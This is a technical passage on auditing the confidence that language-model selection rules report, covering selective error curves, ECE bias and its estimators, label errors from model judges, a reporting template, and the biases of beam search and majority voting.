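coverage(t) = share of all outputs with p_i ≥ t

selective error(t) = share of wrong outputs among those with p_i ≥ t

Lowering t traces a curve of selective error against coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, compares this curve with the flat line for rejecting outputs at random, where selective error equals the overall error rate at every coverage. A useful confidence score produces a curve well below that line.

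In the easy-and-hard example at N = 1, accepting only the high-confidence outputs gives 50% coverage and 17% selective error. At N = 16, the same threshold gives 98.6% coverage and 34.6% selective error. Like AUROC, the curve of selective error against coverage depends only on how the outputs rank by confidence. Choosing a threshold that keeps the error below a stated limit requires a further procedure, covered in a later section.

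Papers often summarise the curve by the area under it. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* calculates this area by ranking the outputs from most to least confident and averaging the error rates of the top one, the top two, and so on down to the whole set. The most confident outputs have the most influence because they are included in the most error rates. If four of ten outputs are wrong and those four rank last, the area is 0.11. Moving one of them to the top raises it to 0.36.

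*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes averaging a different quantity, the share of all outputs that are both accepted and wrong. The resulting area, called AUGRC, has a simple formula:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

For the ten outputs, AUGRC rises from 0.08 to 0.14 when the wrong output moves to the top. The formula also shows why AUROC can mislead when two rules differ in accuracy. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) raised this problem. A rule with 60% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85 has an AUGRC of 0.116. A rule with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.75 has an AUGRC of 0.028, so it accepts far fewer wrong outputs. Rules with different N usually differ in accuracy, so an audit that compares them should show the curves.

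### How much of the result is chance

If 78% of 200 returned outputs are correct, the 95% interval for the true accuracy is about 6 points either way. Narrowing it to 2 points either way takes roughly 1,650 outputs. The same arithmetic applies within each confidence band. If a fifth of the returned outputs have confidence between 80% and 90%, an auditor needs 1,000 problems to get 200 outputs in that band.

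Chance also inflates ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated rule returns 200 outputs, and the auditor sorts them into ten bins of 20. With true accuracy near 80%, a bin's observed accuracy has a standard deviation of 8.9 points and differs from its mean confidence by about 7 points on average. ECE ignores the direction of each difference, so the differences don't cancel, and the measured ECE is about 7 points although the true value is zero. With 2,000 outputs, it is still about 2 points. The confidence gap doesn't have this bias because differences in opposite directions offset each other.

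Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, demonstrated the bias by simulating a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 outputs each time and confidence values modelled on an image classifier. ECE with 15 equal-width bins was consistently large. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows a smaller bias with a language model. In random subsets of a 771-item test set, mean ECE fell from 26.3 points with 50 items to 24.0 with 500, and its standard deviation fell from 3.8 points to 0.8. The 0.8 figure somewhat understates how much ECE would vary between independent samples, because subsets of 500 drawn from 771 items overlap heavily.

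*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) reports that the upward bias in estimated ECE is larger for better-calibrated models. An audit that compares N = 1 with N = 16 can therefore understate the harm done by selection. If true ECE rose from 0 to 17 points, the estimate from 200 outputs in ten bins would rise from about 7 to a little under 18, so selection would appear to add 10 or 11 points instead of 17.

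Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of outputs give less biased estimates than bins of equal width. Using fewer bins also reduces the bias when samples are small. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) tries setting the number of bins to the cube root of the number of outputs, which gives five bins for 200 outputs and ten for 1,000. An auditor can also estimate the bias and subtract it, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes.

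Roelofs and colleagues suggest another estimator, ECE-sweep, which keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. In their simulations, it did better than the subtraction method for miscalibrated models and worse for perfectly calibrated ones. It assumes that higher confidence always means higher accuracy. They give good reasons to expect this of an ordinary classifier, but a selection rule can break the assumption. If a verifier gives its highest scores to a type of mistake it can't detect, the top bin of selected outputs may be less accurate than the one below.

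Other estimators dispense with bins. Some smooth the accuracy curve instead, though, as *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) observes, they replace the choice of bins with a choice of how much to smooth. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, take a different approach:

- Divide the test outputs into five parts, and use four of them to fit a function that corrects the confidence.
- For each output in the fifth part, note whether the function lowers or raises its confidence. Record p_i − y_i if it lowers it and y_i − p_i if it raises it.
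- Repeat with each part in turn and average the recorded values.

If the function moves every confidence in the right direction, the average estimates the true calibration error. Each move in the wrong direction lowers the estimate. The fifth part had no influence on the function, so chance can't systematically inflate the estimate, which is on average no higher than the true error.

Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators of calibration error on data simulated from 176 real classifiers, so they knew the true error. Most estimators that used the same outputs for fitting and measuring overestimated it in 69–98% of trials, while the versions of V-ECE did so in 13–34%. But ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was statistically tied with the default version of V-ECE in accuracy, so it remains a reasonable choice. The classifiers used tabular data, and half of them had true errors below about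 1.2 points, so the comparison is weak evidence about gaps of 10 or 20 points in language models.

V-ECE can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately, but it defines overconfidence as too much confidence in whichever outcome the model rates as more likely. If an output has a 30% reported chance of being correct and a true chance of 10%, the outcome rated more likely is "wrong". Its reported chance is 70% and its true chance is 90%, so V-ECE counts this as underconfidence. An auditor who wants the everyday meaning of overconfidence should use the sign of p_i − y_i.

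Resampling doesn't give a good confidence interval for ECE because it adds a second round of sampling noise, which pushes ECE up again. *Calibration without Ground Truth* notes that a resampled interval for a smoothed ECE may not even contain the original estimate. It is more useful to simulate a calibrated rule by giving each returned output a random label that is correct with probability p_i, calculating ECE, and repeating this 1,000 times. If the real ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated values, chance is an unlikely explanation. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that tests based on uncorrected ECE reject well-calibrated models too often, a problem this simulation also avoids.

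### Whether the rule chooses well

All the measures so far evaluate the confidence attached to the winner. To judge whether the rule picks good winners, the auditor can compare their accuracy with two baselines. One is the accuracy of a random candidate, found by averaging over all the candidates for each problem. The other is the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, which is the highest accuracy that any choice among those candidates could achieve.

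| N | Random candidate | Returned output | Any candidate correct | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.5% | 59.8% | 73.9% | 40% |
| 16 | 50.5% | 64.6% | 96.3% | 31% |

In the easy-and-hard example, raising the number of candidates from four to 16 makes the returned output more accurate, but the rule achieves a smaller share of the gain that the candidates make possible. A better verifier would help more here than more candidates. If the returned output is no better than a random candidate, the scorer adds nothing, even if its confidence is well calibrated.

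The any-correct share is informative only when a correct answer is hard to guess. On multiple-choice questions with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time.

### Errors in the labels

An audit depends on accurate labels. The safest labels need no judgement because they come from checking the output against a known final number, a unit test for code, or the secret word in the activation study. In that study, Torrielli and colleagues left out a related task because it would have needed a language model to grade the answers. Even exact labels require decisions in advance, such as how to score empty outputs. One of the models they tested returned nothing in 14% of cases, and they counted empty outputs as wrong for every method. Dropping them would have made the model look more accurate.

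Open-ended answers usually need a human or a model as judge. Suppose the true accuracy of returned outputs is 78%, and a model judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 2% of correct ones. It will report an accuracy of

0.78 × 98% + 0.22 × 30% = 83%

If mean confidence is 90%, the audit will find a gap of 7 points instead of 12.

The judge's error rates on ordinary outputs may not apply to selected ones. A wrong answer that has won against 15 others has something that appeals to the verifier, and a judge with similar training may find it convincing too. An auditor should therefore measure the judge's errors on returned outputs. Of 1,000 outputs in the example, the judge passes about 830 and fails 170. If people check 100 from each group and find 92 and 9 correct, the corrected accuracy is

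0.83 × 92% + 0.17 × 9% = 78%

with an interval of about 5 points either way. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge would narrow the interval around 83% without moving it towards the truth.

Judge errors distort the any-correct baseline even more, because a problem counts as solved if the judge passes even one wrong answer. If a judge passes 5% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, a problem whose 16 candidates are all wrong has a 56% chance of appearing to have a correct one.

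Some judges give a probability instead of a verdict. Rounding that probability to a verdict creates an error. If a judge gives each of 100 outputs an 80% chance of being correct, rounding counts all 100 as correct, and a rule that reported 80% confidence appears underconfident by 20 points. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) proposes a version of ECE for probabilistic labels. In its simulations, a model with no error by this measure had an ordinary ECE of about 11.5 points at every sample size from 500 to 10,000. Averaging the judge's probabilities avoids the rounding error, but the probabilities still need to be checked against human labels.

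Wang and colleagues' framework for open-ended questions also uses a model judge to decide which sampled answers mean the same thing. The judge's mistakes in such a system affect both the reported confidence and the labels, so an auditor should check the grouping separately.

### A template for reporting an audit

There are few published examples to copy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* found no calibration results in the public reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It also recommends that evaluators state which confidence signal they tested, since a model's token probabilities may be calibrated when its stated confidence isn't.

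The one-page template below has an example column, which uses the expected results for the easy-and-hard rule on 1,000 problems. Any details missing from the easy-and-hard example are invented.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | Generator and version, prompt, temperature, N, scorer, tie-breaking, fallback | Best-of-16, temperature 1, two-level verifier, random choice among ties |
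| Confidence | Source of the number, any conversion, and the problems used to fit it | Verifier's confidence, fitted on 2,000 other problems |
| Problems | Source, number, grouping of related problems, possible overlap with training data | 1,000 user questions, no shared sources |
| Labels | Method, treatment of unusable outputs, error rates of any judge | Exact final answer; empty outputs count as wrong |
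| Accuracy | Share of returned outputs that are correct, with interval | 64.6% (61.6 to 67.6) |
| Confidence gap | Mean confidence minus accuracy, with interval | +17.4 points (14.5 to 20.4) |
| Reliability | Number of outputs and accuracy in each confidence band | At 83%: 986 outputs, 65% correct. At 18%: 14 outputs, about 1 correct |
| ECE | Value, type and number of bins, and the average for a simulated calibrated rule | 17.4 points, one bin per confidence level; calibrated rule: about 1 |
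| Brier score | Value, calibration term and resolution | 0.255; 0.031; 0.004 |
| AUROC | Value, with interval | 0.52 (interval from resampling problems) |
| Selective error | Error and coverage at each threshold in use, plus the full curve | At 80%: 34.6% error, 98.6% coverage |
| Quality of choice | Accuracy of a random candidate; share of problems with any correct candidate | 50.5%; 96.3% |
| Other settings | The same figures at other values of N and for each generator and task | Gap of 0 at N = 1 and +9.8 points at N = 4 |
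| Scope | Settings covered, and changes that require a new audit | This generator, verifier and N only; repeat after any change |

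## Greedy decoding and beam search

Greedy decoding and beam search choose an output by the model's own token probabilities, with no second model to score the candidates. For an input x and an output made of the tokens y_1 to y_T, the sequence probability is

P(y | x) = P(y_1 | x) × P(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × P(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_(T−1))

The last token is the end token, a marker that closes the text, so stopping has a probability like any word. Programs usually add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves, which ranks texts in the same order and avoids very small numbers.

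### A beam search on a small tree

In an invented example, a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" Its first token is either "Canberra" or "Sydney", and its second is either an end-of-text token or a comma that leads into an explanation.

| Text | First token | Second token | Sequence probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.6 | End token, 0.5 | 0.30 |
| "Canberra," plus an explanation | 0.6 | Comma, 0.5 | 0.30 |
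| "Sydney" | 0.4 | End token, 0.9 | 0.36 |
| "Sydney," plus an explanation | 0.4 | Comma, 0.1 | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding takes "Canberra" and never considers "Sydney" again. The second step is a tie, but the answer is correct either way.

A beam search of width two keeps both cities after the first step. It extends each with both options, giving the four texts in the table, and keeps the two most probable: the finished answer "Sydney" and one of the two "Canberra" texts. Further tokens can't raise a text's probability, so no unfinished text can overtake "Sydney" at 0.36. The search therefore returns "Sydney", which is more probable than the text greedy decoding found but is the wrong answer.

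### Why the winner's probability is not a confidence

The model in the example gives Canberra a total probability of 0.60 but splits it between two wordings. Sydney gets 0.40, nearly all of it on one text. Beam search compares the probabilities of individual texts rather than answers, so it returns Sydney.

Real models spread probability over many more outputs. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) drew 10,000 translations per sentence from an English–French model, and these covered only 24.9% of the model's probability. They also found that the total probability of the 200 candidates from a wide beam search closely matched how often a human translator's version was among them. The model's probabilities were therefore about right as predictions of the exact text a translator would write, but a translation can be correct without matching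 that text.

The penalty on long texts can even give an empty output the highest score. A 40-token translation whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a sequence probability of about 0.013%, so an empty translation scores higher if the model gives the end token a probability of 0.02% at the start.

An error in an early token's probability affects every later comparison. Suppose the right probabilities for the first token were 0.7 for "Canberra" and 0.3 for "Sydney". The finished answers would then score 0.35 and 0.27, and beam search would return "Canberra". The model's error makes the score of every text that starts with "Sydney" a third too high. Greedy decoding is unaffected because "Canberra" still ranks first as the first token. *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (Kumar and Sarawagi, 2019) makes this argument with a similar two-word example.

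As they point out, a wider beam almost always finds a text with a higher score. If a system converts sequence probability to confidence with a fixed formula, its confidence will therefore tend to rise with beam width, whether or not accuracy does. In the example, it would report more confidence in "Sydney" at width two than in "Canberra" at width one. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, where the noise is the error in the token probabilities.

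### Changing the temperature can change the winner

Temperature acts on one step at a time. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each option's probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The first step's 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.692 and 0.308. After "Canberra", both options stay at 0.5. After "Sydney", the end token's 0.9 becomes 0.988.

| Temperature | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | Beam search returns |
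|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | "Sydney" |
| 0.5 | 0.692 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.308 × 0.988 = 0.30 | "Canberra" |

The winner changes at a temperature of about 0.61. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts preserves their order, but token-level temperature can reverse it because the rescaling depends on the path. The program divides by the sum of the options' squared probabilities, which is 0.50 after "Canberra" and 0.82 after "Sydney". Zenn and Geiping (2026) prove in *When are likely answers right?* that no token-level temperature has the same effect as sharpening whole sequences unless these sums are the same on every path.

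Developers often use temperature to correct the confidence of a single final answer, which leaves the answer unchanged. However, applying temperature to tokens before a beam search changes the selection rule.

Chorowski and Jaitly (2016), in *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models*, studied a speech recogniser that transcribed recordings of newspaper text one character at a time. The model was overconfident and put nearly all of its probability on its first choice. When they raised the temperature without retraining the model, beam search found better transcripts. Greedy transcripts stayed the same, because temperature doesn't change the order of the options at a step. They also had to restrict when the search could use the end token, because high temperatures otherwise ended transcripts too early.

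Label smoothing during training then removed much of the overconfidence. It trains a model to give the correct token a probability below 1, here 0.9 or 0.95, and to spread the rest over other tokens. With a beam width of 10 and no separate language model, label smoothing cut the share of wrong words on the test recordings from 14.2% to 10.6%. Greedy decoding improved too, so only part of the gain came from a better search. After smoothing, adjusting the temperature brought no further benefit.

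### Empty outputs and length normalisation

One of Chorowski and Jaitly's recordings shows how strong the preference for short texts can be. Their model gave the correct 15-word transcript a log-probability of −34.5 and an empty transcript −12.5, which makes the empty one more than a billion times as probable.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured how often this happens in translation. They wrote a search guaranteed to find the most probable translation. It keeps the most probable finished translation found so far and drops any partial translation that is already less probable. They ran this search on 2,169 English sentences with a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They scored the German output with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference.

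| Search | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Stahlberg and Byrne found that a translation model's most probable output was empty for more than half of the sentences they tested. Beam search gave good results because it failed to find these empty outputs. Even at width 100, it missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of the sentences. Requiring translations to be more than a quarter as long as the source didn't solve the problem, because many of the results were only slightly longer than that.

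The standard remedy is length normalisation, which divides a text's log-probability by its number of tokens and so ranks texts by their typical token probability instead of their total probability. On the part of the test set where Stahlberg and Byrne could run the comparison, it raised the BLEU of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 and brought translations to about the right length. Ordinary beam search at width 10 without length normalisation still scored higher, at 37.0. Stahlberg and Byrne add that length normalisation has no justification in probability theory and often needs retuning when the beam width changes.

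Length normalisation can also favour padding with predictable tokens. Suppose the explanation after "Sydney," takes six more tokens, including the end token, each with a probability of 0.95. The full text has a sequence probability of 0.029, one twelfth that of the bare answer "Sydney". But it now ranks higher because its typical token probability is 0.64, compared with 0.60 for the bare answer. Both texts give the same wrong answer, and neither of these typical token probabilities is the chance that it is correct.

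Ott and colleagues found a much more harmful case of predictable text in systems that already used length normalisation. In two standard translation datasets, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the training examples had a "translation" that was mostly a copy of the source sentence. A model trained on such data gives starting a copy a low probability, roughly equal to the rate of copies in the data. After about three copied words, however, it gives each further copied word a probability near 1. A narrow beam usually discards the copy at its improbable first word, but a wide beam keeps it long enough for the later words to raise its score above those of the real translations.

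Copies of the source sentence made up 2.6% of the English–French model's outputs at beam width 1 and 3.5% at width 20. To test the cause, Ott and colleagues trained a new model on clean data in which they had replaced 1% of the translations with copies. At width 20, it scored 3.3 BLEU points lower than a model trained on the clean data alone. Filtering the training data and deleting copies from the beam removed most of the loss that wide beams had caused.

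They also note that a model with perfectly accurate probabilities can still return a copy. If 1% of the training translations are copies, and good translations can be worded in so many ways that none reaches 1%, the copy is the most probable text.

### Recalibrating the tokens

Kumar and Sarawagi tested whether better-calibrated token probabilities would make wide beams safer. They measured six published translation models with a version of ECE that covers all the likely tokens at each step, not only the top one. They gave each model the correct preceding words so that its own earlier mistakes couldn't affect the result. ECE still ranged from 2.9 to 9.8 points, and five of the six models were overconfident.

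The end token was much worse calibrated than other tokens. When one English–German model gave it a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, the text ended there only 60% of the time. The Transformer instead gave the end token too little probability.

Their correction first lowers the end token's probability when the model has not yet attended to much of the source sentence. It then sets a temperature for each token based on the token's probability and how widely the model's attention is spread over the source. They fitted it on 2,000 examples. In the table, the loss from widening the beam is the drop in BLEU from width 10 to width 80, or from 4 to 12 for the Transformer.

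| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Loss from widening, before | Loss from widening, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Vietnamese, recurrent | 9.8 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| English–German, recurrent, 4 layers | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| English–German, recurrent, 8 layers | 5.0 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| German–English, recurrent (GNMT) | 3.3 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| German–English, recurrent (NMT) | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
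| English–German, Transformer | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Recalibration roughly halved the average loss, which suggests that miscalibrated tokens cause part of the damage. But Kumar and Sarawagi measured the losses on a development set that also supplied some of the fitting examples. The Transformer had the lowest ECE of the six models before recalibration and the largest loss, so average token calibration is a poor guide to which model a wide beam will harm.

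A single temperature for all tokens reduced ECE almost as much as the paper's correction in most of the models, but it lowered BLEU in five of the six, by 0.1 or 0.2 points. The paper's correction mostly left BLEU unchanged or raised it by up to 0.4 points. Two adjustments that calibrate token probabilities about equally well can therefore lead beam search to different outputs.

Calibrated token probabilities also don't guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole output. Kumar and Sarawagi used each model to predict the BLEU score of its own translations. Recalibrating the token probabilities brought these predictions closer to the actual scores for the recurrent models but made no difference for the Transformer.

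In use, a model continues from its own words, which may contain mistakes. *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) measured how this affects calibration in an English–German Transformer. The gap between token confidence and accuracy averaged 1.39 points when the model saw the correct preceding words and 15.83 points when it saw its own. Some of this increase probably comes from the labels. The study counted a token as correct if it matched the reference translation after alignment, so a valid synonym could count as an error.

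They also compared beam widths of 10 and 100. For a model trained without label smoothing, token ECE rose from 20.8 to 22.6 points with the wider beam, and BLEU fell by 0.6. With ordinary label smoothing, ECE rose from 14.3 to 14.8 and BLEU stayed level. With a stronger version that smooths most where the model is most confident, ECE rose from 5.1 to 5.2 and BLEU rose by 0.3. Widening the beam added little to the calibration error already present at width 10. These figures measure calibration on tokens, but an auditor needs the confidence gap for whole outputs.

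### Sequence probability in current language models

Zenn and Geiping tested Qwen and Olmo models with up to 8 billion parameters on six sets of questions and tasks. Across the questions in a set, a model's more probable outputs were usually more likely to be correct. This relationship was strongest on MATH500, a set of competition problems. On a test of following formatting instructions, it was negative for models without instruction training. They grouped the outputs into ten bins and averaged each bin before calculating the correlations, which makes the correlations look stronger than they would be for single outputs.

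Among 32 answers to the same question, the relationship mostly disappeared, with correlations centred on zero in every set except MATH500. The answers were drawn at a low temperature, which tends to make them similar and may have hidden a weak relationship.

Zenn and Geiping found that sequence probability was a weak indicator of correctness among texts for the same question, which are what beam search compares. It was a better indicator across different questions, which is the comparison an operator makes when deciding which answers to trust. Sequence probability may therefore be more useful for judging the returned output than for choosing it. In Zenn and Geiping's tests, length-normalised beam search with widths up to three often gave less accurate answers than ordinary low-temperature sampling.

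In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested a newer form of beam search, which extends solutions by a whole reasoning step at a time, on 5,975 questions from mathematics, science, medicine and logic. At width k, the search generates k continuations of each of the k partial solutions and keeps the best k of the resulting k². One version scored partial solutions by perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability of the tokens and so is related to length-normalised sequence probability. In that version, going from width 1 to width 4 left Qwen's accuracy unchanged and lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9.

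With a separate model scoring each reasoning step, the same search raised the accuracy of all three, by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The search procedure was the same, so the harm came from the score. Dalal and colleagues explain the difference by the amount of noise in the scores. In their simplified model, which has one correct candidate, the largest useful number of candidates is

1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

where Δ is the true quality advantage of the correct candidate and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the two are equal, the limit is between two and three candidates. Halving the noise raises it to about eight. They describe the limit as cautious, because a beam that keeps several candidates can lose first place to a wrong one and still recover. Computing cost kept them from testing widths above four.

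According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), sampling has replaced beam search for most open-ended writing. Where developers still use beam search, as in translation, the textbook recommends widths of two to five. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) found that about half of the languages it covered benefited from a wider beam of seven candidates, so the best width may depend on the language.

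Researchers also use beam search to measure how much training text a model has memorised. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) adds up the probabilities of many texts that nearly match a passage. In tests on *Winnie the Pooh*, the average total differed by less than 5% between beam widths. Sequence probability requires no conversion here because the aim is to measure how likely a model is to produce certain texts.

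### Checks for a beam search audit

The general audit applies to beam search without changes, but beam width, output length and the end token need separate tests.

An auditor can run the search on the same problems at several beam widths, such as 1 (greedy decoding), 2, 5, 10 and 20, using the deployed system's formula for converting sequence probability into confidence. If mean confidence rises with width while accuracy stays level or falls, the search is finding texts whose scores are too high, and a formula fitted at one width is unreliable at another.

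Counting the problems whose result changes between beam widths reveals small effects that overall accuracy can hide. If widening the beam turns 40 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right out of 1,000 problems, accuracy falls by only 2 points, which is within the margin of error of either accuracy figure alone. But if widening made no difference on average, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

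An audit should plot accuracy and mean confidence against output length, and count empty and unfinished outputs separately. Accuracy often falls with length because hard problems need longer solutions, which doesn't harm calibration if confidence falls equally. Overconfidence in the shortest outputs together with underconfidence in the longest suggests that the length penalty has carried over into the confidence formula. Where reference solutions exist, the audit should also compare their lengths with those of the outputs returned at each beam width. If outputs get shorter as the beam widens, the search may be starting to find truncated texts.

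An auditor can test the end token by giving the model reference solutions one token at a time and recording the probability of ending at each position. The auditor then groups the positions by this probability and checks how often the reference ends in each group. An average over all tokens would hide a problem, because a 200-token solution ends only once. A quicker check is to add up the end-token probabilities over all positions in 1,000 reference solutions. A calibrated model's total should be close to 1,000, and a much higher total means that the model tends to stop too early. The auditor should also read a sample of the texts that the search returned to check that they are complete, since a model that stops correctly after a reference text may not do so after its own.

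## Majority voting over sampled answers

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, counts answers instead of texts, so it avoids the error that led beam search to return "Sydney" in the last section's example. Many systems also report the winning answer's share of the votes as their confidence. In ten samples from the model in that example, Canberra would get six votes on average, so the reported confidence would be about 60%.

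An answer can win with less than half of the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time but scatters its errors over many wrong answers. The book also claims that accuracy keeps rising with the number of samples, which is true only for questions where the correct answer is the model's most common one. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that if a wrong answer is the most common, extra votes make that answer more stable. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and a single wrong answer 60% of the time, the vote is right 40% of the time with one sample, 27% with ten and 8% with 50.

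### Agreement is not correctness

Reading a vote share as the model's confidence assumes that the frequencies of its answers match its degrees of belief. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) calls this assumption sampling faithfulness. Even if it holds, the model's beliefs may be wrong. The frequencies also depend on the prompt. In tests with 16 samples per question, rewording a question changed the top answer's share by 16 percentage points on average, though some of that change is sampling noise.

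*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models (2025). On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often (82% on average, against 89%), but the model was slightly more accurate (52% against 48%).

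On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran the question, although on average only two or three did. Because the participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model version, Ding repeated the test on 48 questions with a recorded version of GPT-4.1 and again found 89% agreement and 48% accuracy.

Agreement between different models is also weak evidence that an answer is correct. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 shared questions, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of those 14 (71%). Given each model's preference for certain options, Ding would expect 38%.

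Counting the votes differently can't fix most wrong results either. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), votes over 16 samples were right 78.4% of the time. In 57% of the cases where the vote was wrong, none of the 16 samples had the correct answer.

### Why the winning share is too high

The winning answer's share of the votes tends to overstate even how often the model gives that answer, because the same samples are used to pick the winner and to measure its support. If a model gives each of two answers with 50% probability and the system draws ten samples, the winner's share averages about 62%.

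| Split of the votes | How often it occurs | Winner's share |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 24.6% | 50% |
| 6–4 | 41.0% | 60% |
| 7–3 | 23.4% | 70% |
| 8–2 | 8.8% | 80% |
| 9–1 or 10–0 | 2.1% | 90% or 100% |

The winning answer's share of the votes averages 62%, though the true probability of either answer is 50%. This is the optimizer's curse with vote shares as the estimates. More samples reduce the bias slowly. The average is still 56% with 50 samples and 54% with 100.

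Counting votes in fresh samples removes the bias, as does the sample splitting described earlier. The system picks the winner from the first ten samples, draws ten more and reports the share of new samples that give the same answer. That share averages 50%.

### Two estimates with opposite biases

Wang and colleagues compare these two ways of counting in Sem-ECE, their framework for open-ended questions. The same-sample estimate is the winning answer's share of the votes used to select it, and the held-out estimate is its share of a separate set of votes. They judge both against an ideal, the true probability of the model's most likely answer.

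The held-out share is an unbiased estimate of the probability of the answer the vote returned. But the vote sometimes returns the runner-up, which has a lower probability, so the held-out share falls below the ideal on average. The table shows both biases for a model with two possible answers, with ten samples used for the vote and ten others for the held-out share.

| True probabilities | Average same-sample share | Average held-out share |
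|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 62.3% | 50.0% |
| 55% and 45% | 62.9% | 51.2% |
| 60% and 40% | 64.7% | 54.7% |
| 70% and 30% | 71.2% | 66.0% |
| 90% and 10% | 90.0% | 89.9% |

When the two answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the vote returns the less likely one 27% of the time (with ties broken at random). The held-out average of 54.7% correctly reflects this mix of returned answers, but it is slightly further from the ideal of 60% than the same-sample average is. For an audit of returned outputs, the probability of the returned answer is a more relevant target than that ideal.

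Wang and colleagues derive formulas for close contests. Let Δ be the difference between the two highest answer probabilities, p their sum and n the number of votes that choose the winner, and let z = Δ√(n/p). Then

same-sample bias ≈ +√(p/n) × [φ(z) − z × Φ(−z)]

held-out bias ≈ −√(p/n) × z × Φ(−z)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(−z) is approximately the chance that the runner-up wins. The two biases are equally large at z ≈ 0.61. In closer contests the held-out estimate is nearer the ideal, and in less close ones the same-sample estimate is nearer, until the lead is so large that the two hardly differ. With 50 votes and only two answers, they are equally far from the ideal when the probabilities are about 54% and 46%.

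The held-out share is lower on average, so it reduces ECE when agreement among the model's answers exceeds its accuracy. Wang and colleagues assume this kind of overconfidence in their proof. A lower ECE therefore doesn't show that the held-out share estimates the ideal better. When the vote is moderately close, the held-out share lowers ECE by underestimating the ideal.

### Tests on five commercial models

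Wang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from each of five models on three sets of open-ended questions: SimpleQA (short factual questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) and PopQA (questions about lesser-known people and things). GPT-5.4, one of the five models, grouped the answers. For the same-sample estimate, they used all 50 answers both to choose the winner and to count its votes. For the held-out estimate, they chose the winner from 25 answers and counted its votes among the other 25, averaging over ten random splits. They also averaged the confidence that the models stated in their answers.

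| Question set | Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, same-sample share | ECE, held-out share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 51.5 | 19.8 | 17.9 |
| SimpleQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 20.3 | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| SimpleQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 37.7 | 18.1 | 17.2 |
| SimpleQA | Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 60.6 | 36.5 | 34.9 |
| SimpleQA | Mistral Large | 26.0% | 60.2 | 52.2 | 51.2 |
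| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.4 | 10.1% | 68.0 | 47.0 | 45.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.5% | 45.6 | 45.7 | 44.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 15.1% | 79.2 | 53.6 | 52.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Grok 4.20 | 6.9% | 73.2 | 59.8 | 58.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Mistral Large | 5.3% | 81.4 | 68.7 | 67.5 |
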